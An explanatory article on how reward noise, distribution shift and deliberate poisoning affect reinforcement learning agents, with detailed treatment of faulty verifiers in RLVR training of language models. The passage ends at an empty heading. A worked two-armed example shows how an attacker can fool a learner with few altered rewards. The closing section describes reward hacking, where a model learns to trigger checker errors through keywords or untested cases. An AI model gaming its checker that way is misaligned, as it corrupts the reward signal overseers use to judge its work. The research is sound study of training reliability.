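# How noisy data, distribution shift and attacks affect reinforcement learning agents that learn from raw experience

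## How an agent learns from its own experience, and three ways the experience can mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's use in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and in controllers for robots and cars. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming.

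A reinforcement learning agent learns about its task only from a record of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The agent produces this record itself by acting, and no teacher supplies the right action. The record can be wrong because a sensor misreads, a program that marks answers rejects a correct one, the world changes after the agent has adapted to it, or somebody alters the rewards on purpose. Researchers study these problems as noise, distribution shift and poisoning, and the damage can differ greatly between them even when the same share of the record is wrong.

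### The learning loop

An agent chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. Every so often, an update adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more probable, and the agent continues with the changed policy.

The usual mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the current state and action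 settle the probabilities of what comes next, and earlier history adds nothing. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward from step t onward with later rewards counting less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

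Most algorithms work with averages of this return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the policy's average behaviour in that state. An update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

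The agent has to estimate all these quantities from its record. Many algorithms estimate the value of one state partly from their own estimate for the next state, which reduces the data they need but also passes errors back to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, an estimate that is 10 too high for one state makes the training target for the state before it 9 too high.

Algorithms also differ in whose data they learn from. On-policy methods use data the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods can use data from another policy, such as an older version of the agent, a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes on-policy methods as simpler and generally more reliable, and off-policy methods as more flexible but less stable. An off-policy agent typically stores its past interactions in a replay buffer and samples from it for each update.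 This lets the agent reuse scarce experience, but a false record also stays in the buffer and can enter many updates.

### Verifiable rewards for language models

The same loop trains language models. The question is the state, the model's answer is the action, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. Earlier methods trained a second neural network to predict human preferences and used its scores as rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, replaced that network with a verifier, a function that compares the final number with an answer key or checks that a text obeys a stated constraint. The verifier gives a fixed reward if the check succeeds and none if it fails. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method.

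A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a separate network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate the value that serves as a baseline for the advantage. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, the verifier scores each answer, and the group's own average becomes the baseline:

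advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then makes every token (word or word fragment) of an answer more or less probable according to that answer's advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 answers and rule-based rewards, and the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

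A single marking error can change the training signal for a whole group of answers. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer (a false positive), that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.48, and the advantage of each right answer falls to the same value. A false negative, where the verifier rejects a right answer, can have a larger effect. If only one of 16 answers to a hard question is right, its advantage should be +3.87. If the verifier rejects it, all 16 rewards are zero, no answer differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a group contributes to the update only through the spread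 of its rewards, however many of its answers are wrong.

GRPO often isn't strictly on-policy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the training program split them into 16 batches and updated the policy after each. By the last batch, the policy had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers. GRPO compensates by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the text's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, with a limit on how much that ratio can count. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

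### How an error changes the next data

When an agent draws a wrong conclusion, it acts on it, and its actions determine what it records next. A classifier that learns from labelled photographs, by contrast, sees the same pictures and labels on every pass, no matter how many mistakes it makes in training.

The smallest case that shows this is a bandit problem, an MDP with one state, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" (as on a slot machine) and receives a reward. Suppose the reward is always 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability 0.7 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B. A naive learner pulls each arm once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A's first pull gives 0 and B's gives 1. A's average then stays at 0 and B's stays above 0, so the learner pulls B forever, even though every reward was correct and nobody tampered with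 anything. A supervised learner with a table of 1,000 pulls of each arm might make the same bad guess from the first rows, but the remaining rows would correct it, whereas the bandit learner never collects the data that would correct its guess because it never pulls A again.

The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing the action that looks worse. Exploration gives up some reward and never covers everything. RLVR has the same limitation. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that a policy can improve only on answers it has already sampled, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares RLVR to a bandit problem in which rewards are rare.

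Feedback can also make an error grow. If a verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the update makes that kind more probable, so the next groups contain more of them for the verifier to accept. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The verifier's error rate also depends on the model it is checking. In one study they cover, a verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one. Those figures compare different models, so how much the error rate changes during a single training run is still an open question. But a verifier's accuracy measured before training describes its performance on the initial policy, and may not hold for the policy that training produces.

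### What produces the error, and whether it responds to the learner

Noise means errors in rewards, observations or actions that nobody introduced to mislead the learner. Its effect depends partly on where it enters. Bordne and Biedenkapp point out that random errors in the agent's actions leave it with a proper MDP. A motor that overshoots at random only makes the next state less certain, and the transition function P can account for that. Errors in observations break the Markov property, because the same reading can come from several states and the latest reading no longer contains all the information the agent needs. The agent then faces a partially observable MDP, a harder problem in which it has to infer the state from a history of readings.

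The source of noise does not respond to the learner, but the learner may still come to exploit the noise. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. They call it systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as the answer's format or a keyword. A policy can learn to cause a systematic error, for example by writing the keyword, but it cannot learn to cause a random one.

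Distribution shift is harder to pin down, because authors use the term for different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five parts that can change:

- the state in which an episode starts;
- the way a state produces an observation;
- the implementation of the policy, for example the numerical precision of the hardware;
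- the transition dynamics;
- the reward rule.

By their definition, a shift occurs only if one of these changes. For example, if obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every observation is different, but there is no shift unless the rule changes. Data that differ only because learning has changed the agent's policy don't count as a shift either.

That restriction suits their purpose of making people state exactly what a robustness test has tested, but it is too narrow for a study of learning. An update that assumes fresh data goes wrong on stale data whether the environment or the policy has changed. The wider sense of the term is more useful here: a difference between the data that an update assumes, or has fitted, and the data that the agent now meets. A shift in this sense has no goal. It can happen independently of the agent's learning, as when a floor gets slippery, or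 because of it, since each update makes the older data a little less representative.

A shift can also go unnoticed at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts in the left of two positions in 70% of episodes, and an accurate camera shows which side it is on. Later, the agent starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, but the camera now mirrors the picture, so it still shows the agent starting on the left 70% of the time. The agent can detect the change only when it moves and sees itself go the wrong way.

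Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data an agent learns from. Wu and colleagues list observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself among the targets. An attacker chooses which records to change, and one who can watch the learner can base that choice on what the learner has learned so far. Nobody chooses the errors from a faulty sensor or the effects of a slippery floor in this way. An error rate alone is therefore a poor description of an attack.

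### Learning robustness and the robustness of a finished policy

Most research on robust reinforcement learning studies how agents perform in deployment, not how misleading experience affects their learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as an agent's ability to maintain its performance in deployment when conditions change slightly. It sets poisoning aside and covers evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the inputs of a trained policy. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts earlier work by whether it addresses deployment shifts in observations, actions or dynamics. The standard defence is to train the policy against the worst disturbance from a permitted set, so that it has trained under bad conditions before it is deployed.

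Bordne and Biedenkapp study what they call learning robustness, which is whether an algorithm can learn the task at all from noisy samples. This is separate from the robustness of the learned policy, and either can exist without the other. A robot trained in a perfect simulator may fall over in a gust of wind, and an algorithm that copes well with false rewards may still produce a policy that fails when the camera is smudged.

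There is some evidence that agents are more easily disrupted during training than at deployment. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2022 benchmark by Glossop and colleagues, who added noise to cart-pole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Noise during training did considerably more harm than the same noise at deployment. Agents trained with noisy observations did worse at every level of test noise than agents trained without noise. This is only one small task, but the result conflicts with the natural advice to train an agent under the conditions it is expected to meet.

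It is also a little puzzling, because noise that averages to zero should cancel out over a long run if the learner gives early and late samples equal weight. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspect that neural networks don't weight samples equally because of plasticity loss, a declining ability to fit new data as training goes on.

### Two arms under noise, shift and attack

The two arms are simple enough to work each threat through exactly. Start with noise, and suppose that a faulty meter flips 20% of all rewards at random, 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s. Gupta and Joshi give the formula for the average that the learner then sees:

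observed mean = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true mean

Here ρ⁺ is the rate of false positives and ρ⁻ the rate of false negatives, both 0.2. The factor in brackets is the meter's Youden index, which matters a lot for language models with faulty checkers. Arm A's average drops from 0.70 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62, and arm B's stays at 0.50. A still looks better, so a learner that keeps sampling both arms will find it. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.12, and the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner needs about (0.20 / 0.12)² = 2.8 times as many. The noisy rewards also vary slightly more, which raises the figure to 2.9. Random flips reverse the order only when they affect more than half of the rewards.

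More data does not help the learner that stops exploring after one pull of each arm. Its chance of getting stuck on B in the way described above rises from 15% to 19%.

Without the meter, every reward the learner records is accurate, but a change in the world can still mislead it. Suppose the learner has pulled A 1,000 times and collected about 700 when A's probability of paying falls to 0.3. If it averages over all its past rewards, it will keep preferring A for about another 1,000 pulls, until its total is 700 + 300 = 1,000 from 2,000 pulls and its average has fallen to 0.5, the same as the other option's. By then it has collected about 200 less than it would have by switching at once.

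This change eventually shows up because the learner is pulling the arm that got worse. If B had risen to 0.9 instead, a learner that had settled on A would have no record of the change.

A learner can adapt faster by forgetting old rewards. If it averaged only the last 100 pulls of each arm, it would detect the drop in A's rewards after about 50 pulls instead of 1,000. But a short memory also makes it more vulnerable to noise. When the arms don't change and the rewards are clean, a comparison of 100 pulls each ranks the arms wrongly about 0.2% of the time. When a fifth of the rewards are flipped, the error rate rises to about 4%.

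An attacker can mislead the learner with no more errors than the faulty meter made. If the attacker turns 1s into 0s on just over 20% of A's pulls and leaves B alone, A's recorded average falls from 0.70 to just under 0.50, and B looks better. Random errors at a 20% rate slowed the learner down, but the attacker's errors lead it to the wrong answer. More data only makes the learner more confident that B is better.

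The number of rewards an attacker must alter depends on the learner. Against one that averages 1,000 pulls of each arm, the attacker must alter a little over 200. Against the learner that remembers only the last 100 pulls of each arm, 21 are enough, or a few more for a safe margin. Theorists who prove guarantees against such attacks call the total amount that an adversary may alter the corruption budget. Forgetting protected the learner from a changing world, but it also cut the budget needed to fool it by a factor of about ten. The attacker can stop once the learner has moved to B, because the learner then stops pulling A, and A's last 100 records stay as the attacker left them.

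## A language model trained with a checker that errs at random

In the two-armed example, random flips slowed the learner down but left the better arm ahead. Something similar happens when a verifier makes random mistakes about a language model's answers. Two groups trained models with 30% or 40% of the verifier's marks reversed, and accuracy fell by only two to four points, while a third group calls noisy data destructive. The groups' results disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and much of the remaining difference comes from the kind of error each group studied.

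Checkers used in practice err often enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of the correct answers to MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

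Suppose that the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. On average, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

This is the Youden index, J, the factor that shrank the gap between the two arms. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The rule-based checker above has a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50.

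GRPO, the algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward. That removes whatever all the answers have in common, including the ρ⁺ that even wrong answers collect on average, and leaves only the difference J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise also changes. If p is the share of wrong answers, the verifier rewards a share q = (1 − ρ⁻) − Jp of all answers, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

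advantage gap = J / σ

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. In a large group where half the answers are right, the verifier rewards 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 45% of them. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.497, so the gap in average normalized reward between right and wrong answers is 0.7 / 0.497 = 1.41. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Right answers still get more reward on average, but the errors shrink the gap by about 30%.

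The same verifier shrinks the gap more on hard questions. If only 10% of the answers are right, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.86, a 44% drop. Out of every 100 answers, the verifier rewards 8 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so just over half of the answers it rewards are wrong.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues turn the advantage gap into an equation for how the share of wrong answers to one question changes during training:

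dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here t is training time and η the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the update compares right answers with wrong ones and therefore needs both in the sample. The other arises because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the network's underlying score changes. Everything in the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J settles the direction:

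- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls toward 0.
- If J is zero, the reward carries no information and the share only drifts by chance.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers rises toward 1.

For any positive J, the equation leads to the same end point as it does with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

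That estimate is reasonable early on but too optimistic later. With the error rates from the worked case, the equation gives progress about 1.4 times slower than with a perfect verifier when half the answers are wrong. Cutting the wrong share from 50% to 10% takes 1.7 times as many steps, and cutting it to 1% takes 3.3 times as many. False negatives cause the late slowdown. When a perfect verifier marks a nearly perfect model, the rewards hardly vary, so a rare wrong answer gets a large negative advantage. A verifier that keeps rejecting right answers keeps the rewards varied, which makes that negative advantage smaller. The wrong share eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t with false negatives, compared with 1/t² without them.

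The claim about the end point has two limits. If the model never samples a right answer to a question, p stays at 1 however good the verifier is. The equation also leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with it, training settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the push from the reward, so training settles with more wrong answers and noise does lower the final accuracy.

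### Tests with independent flips

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, and treated the unit test results as the truth. During training they flipped these results at random, separately for each of the eight answers in a group. They did not penalize the model for departing from a reference model. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 update steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

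| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The boundary is at J = 0, as the equation predicts. The claim about the end point remains untested, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where longer runs would have ended. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation suggests. The push toward wrong answers there is about a fifteenth as strong as the push toward right ones under perfect marking, yet the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that a failing model writes longer answers that run past the length limit, and the training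 software gives those a reward of zero whether or not they were on the way to being right.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-training rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since training without false negatives should finish faster. The difficulty of the problems explains the result better. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, a group of eight answers has an average advantage gap of about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.60 if they are all false positives, because there are many more wrong answers to accept by mistake than right ones to reject. On questions that the model usually gets right, false negatives should do more damage.

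Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters which marks flip together. They trained on 374 problems and validated on 90 from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Their main experiment flipped every test result for all 16 answers to a question together, with a new random draw each time the question came up. A flip rate of f makes both error rates equal to f, so J is 1 − 2f. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over two fixed evaluations late in training. The model scored 0.487 before training.

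| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At checker error rates up to 20%, the observed loss is under a point, but the intervals include losses of nearly three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and a different set of problems would add more variation. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe error rate.

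Whole-group flips are also an especially mild kind of noise. Turning every reward r into 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage in the group without changing its size. The update is therefore the clean update with probability 1 − f and its negative with probability f, which averages to the clean update multiplied by 1 − 2f. The standard deviation of the group's rewards does not grow, so there is no extra loss on hard questions. For example, consider a group of 16 answers with one right answer. If whole groups flip 10% of the time, the right answer is the only one rewarded in 90% of cases. If each answer's mark flips separately at the same rate, the group contains 1.5 false positives on average, which compete with the right answer.

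The comparison of noise structures at a 10% flip rate fits this account, although most settings had only one or two runs. The scores are from the end of training.

| Marks that flip together | Qwen3 8B (runs) | GLM4 9B (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for all answers to a question | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for all answers to a question | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
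| All results for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| None; each result flips separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

The penalty for badly formatted answers makes the noise look even milder. An answer with no properly marked block of code received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues never altered that penalty. Even when half of all groups were flipped, the model could learn from it to finish its answer in the required format, and early in training many answers hit the length limit before doing so. An unknown part of the rise from 0.487 to about 0.89 therefore came from better formatting, which the noise could not affect.

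*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of random flips. By Gupta and Joshi's account of the paper, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as J = 0 implies. The low starting score suggests that here, too, much of the gain came from learning to present answers in a form the checker could parse.

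### Answer keys that are wrong every time

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further than random flips and trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that of a model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "wrong" answers, drawn at random, and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the software had failed to recognize two forms of the same expression as equivalent.

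They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list. The researchers inspected samples of the judge's decisions by hand until a sample of 100 contained no mistakes. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Some correct answers may have slipped through, in which case the results below understate the harm. If only 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers had been correct, the chance of finding 8 correct ones in the first sample of 20 would have been about 1%.

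Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong keys for three passes through the data. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, and Zhu and Kang saw no share small enough to be harmless.

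They also tested errors that people had made. BIRD is a data set for Text2SQL, the task of turning a question in plain English into a database query. One author proposed corrections to 600 randomly chosen training examples, and another checked them independently. They corrected 372 of the examples, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set when trained on the original examples.

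### Why the results differ

Rad and colleagues' equation describes one question at a time, and applying it that way removes most of the apparent contradiction. When independent flips affect 30% of marks, J is 0.4 for every question. If 30% of the answer keys are wrong instead, J is 1 for questions with correct keys and negative for the rest. A wrong key makes the verifier reject every right answer and accept any wrong answer that matches the key, so J equals minus the rate at which the model's wrong answers match. The average error rate can be similar in both cases, but wrong keys train the model to give wrong answers to some questions.

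Repeating problems widens the difference between random checker errors and a wrong answer key. Plesner and colleagues drew 48 problems per step for about 260 steps from a pool of 374, so each problem came up about 33 times, with a new random draw each time. A wrong key would be wrong all 33 times, but at a random flip rate of 30%, the chance that most of the 33 draws are wrong is 0.8%.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. Zhu and Kang's keys were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had made, so the same model matched them easily. Its average reward in training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and the entropy of its output, a measure of variety, was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model collects rewards for errors it was already inclined to make and stops exploring alternatives. The model would almost never match keys made of random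 numbers, so by the equation J should be close to zero and little should change, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Rare accidental matches may be the cause, because the only rewarded answer in a group gets a very large advantage regardless of its quality.

The drops in score that the two groups report look fairly compatible once the type of error is clear. Lv and colleagues' model scored 3.8 points lower when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions. When half the questions had wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang's model scored a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500 and up to about 7 points lower on the other tests. One group describes a drop of that size as tolerance, while the other calls it destruction. Three points can matter a lot to a company deciding whether to pay for better labels.

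The remaining differences come from how each group trained its models. When the number of training steps is fixed, slower learning lowers the final accuracy, so Rad and colleagues' models might have regained some of the lost accuracy with more steps. More training would probably not have helped Zhu and Kang's models, which had stopped improving by the third pass.

Clipping, which limits how much a changed probability can affect an update, may have protected some of the runs. Plesner and colleagues show that their averaging argument is exact only inside the clipping limits. Outside them, the reversed and unreversed versions of an advantage no longer cancel, and the remainder pulls the policy back toward the one that generated the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that runs by El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), which used no clipping and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, lost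 0.2 to 30.7 points to independent flips. When they restored clipping in a short test, the noisy run gained about 6 points.

The choice of model also matters, though nobody has established why. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. In Plesner and colleagues' set-up, the same model was unstable even when the checker made no errors. Its validation score peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. A single run with 10% of groups flipped ended higher, at 0.542, so noise was evidently not the main problem there. Most of the evidence for noise tolerance comes from the Qwen family and may not carry over to other models.

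Errors in real verifiers are less random than independent coin flips but less systematic than wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang object to random flips as a model of RLVR because rule-based checkers are deterministic. A checker that cannot parse a certain form of a right answer will reject that form every time. Errors also cluster on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. J can therefore be high over a whole benchmark while the verifier gives little guidance on the hard problems, where the model has the most to learn. A separate danger is that a policy can learn to trigger some errors.

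### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can undo random noise on average. Before RLVR existed, Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, borrowed this idea from research on mislabelled training data and applied it to control tasks and Atari games. They made a table of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one, then inverted it to get a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. On five Atari games, the substitute raised a standard algorithm's average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

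Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the method to language models. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as the true rewards.

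The correction restores the average but increases the variation, because dividing by J enlarges the random fluctuations along with the signal. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples a learner needs grows by a factor of at most 1/J², the same square that appeared in the two-armed example. This bound is about 2 for J = 0.7 and 25 for J = 0.2.

Applying the backward correction before GRPO normalizes the rewards does not change the advantages. The correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO cancels both operations when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

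Both formulas so far require both error rates, and false-positive rates are often hard to estimate. Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by ρ⁻ and the update for a rejected answer by ρ⁻ − 1. If ρ⁻ = 0.2, these multipliers are +0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and, since probabilities add up to 1, right ones more likely. To estimate ρ⁻ during training, the method uses a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training, even under noise that violated their assumptions, and that the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise.

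Zhu and Kang found no such benefit when they tested the forward correction with the true noise rates and wrong answer keys for half the training questions. Neither it nor the four other modified algorithms they tried consistently outperformed plain GRPO. Models trained on the uncorrected BIRD examples with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected examples, and the forward correction made one model, GPT-OSS-120B, perform worse. They did not test the backward correction.

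The correction fails because it uses one error rate for all questions, whereas a wrong key produces errors on one question every time and none on the others. With ρ⁻ = 0.5, the forward correction gives a weight of +0.5 to every accepted answer and −0.5 to every rejected one. On a question with a wrong key, a wrong answer that matches the key gets +0.5 and the right answer gets −0.5, just as they would have without any correction. The backward version would fail in the same way, because it also preserves the order of accepted and rejected answers. Doing better would require identifying the wrong keys, which could then be fixed directly.

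There is clearer evidence that repairing the checker or the data helps. *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) adds a small language model that rechecks the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 54.46 with this addition, compared with 51.82 for the rule-based checker alone. In the Text2SQL experiment, correcting 372 examples by hand raised each of the five models' scores by at least 5.7 points.

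## A checker whose errors the model can learn to trigger

Like wrong answer keys, checker errors that depend on what the model writes are systematic and can harm training. For example, a checker may wrongly reward an answer that contains a certain keyword or falls into a case that the tests don't cover. Its error rate can then rise as the model learns to write such answers.

### How the error rate changes during training

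Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, 20 right and 80 wrong, and 4 of the wrong ones contain a keyword that makes the checker accept them. The false-positive rate is 4/80 = 5%. The checker accepts every right answer, so its Youden index J is 0.95, which would be excellent if the errors were random.

Now suppose training makes all 24 accepted answers more common by the same factor until the rejected ones disappear. Of every 100 answers, 83 are then right and 17 are wrong but contain the keyword. Accuracy has quadrupled, but the checker now accepts every wrong answer the model still writes, so its false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%. Learning also stops, because all answers get the same reward.

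*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of filtering as a baseline. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy for a given question keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions, here five right for every one wrong. Real training doesn't reach that optimum exactly, and the proportions can move either way. If they move toward the keyword, the checker might later accept 40 answers in 100, with only 16 of them right. The reward would then have risen from 24% to 40% while accuracy fell from 20% to 16%.

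Researchers call this reward hacking: the reward that the agent trains on goes up while performance on the intended task goes down. It requires no attacker and no intention to cheat, only a reward that differs from the goal and an update that follows the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it happens with a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers that the checker accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). It falls when

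p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift toward wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the checker accepts more answers overall.

Two effects drive q in their analysis. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more strongly the update favours them. Second, the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones can also make accepted errors either more or less likely relative to right answers. An increase in the share of errors can therefore lead to further increases, but it doesn't have to.

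### Decimal sums with a faulty checker

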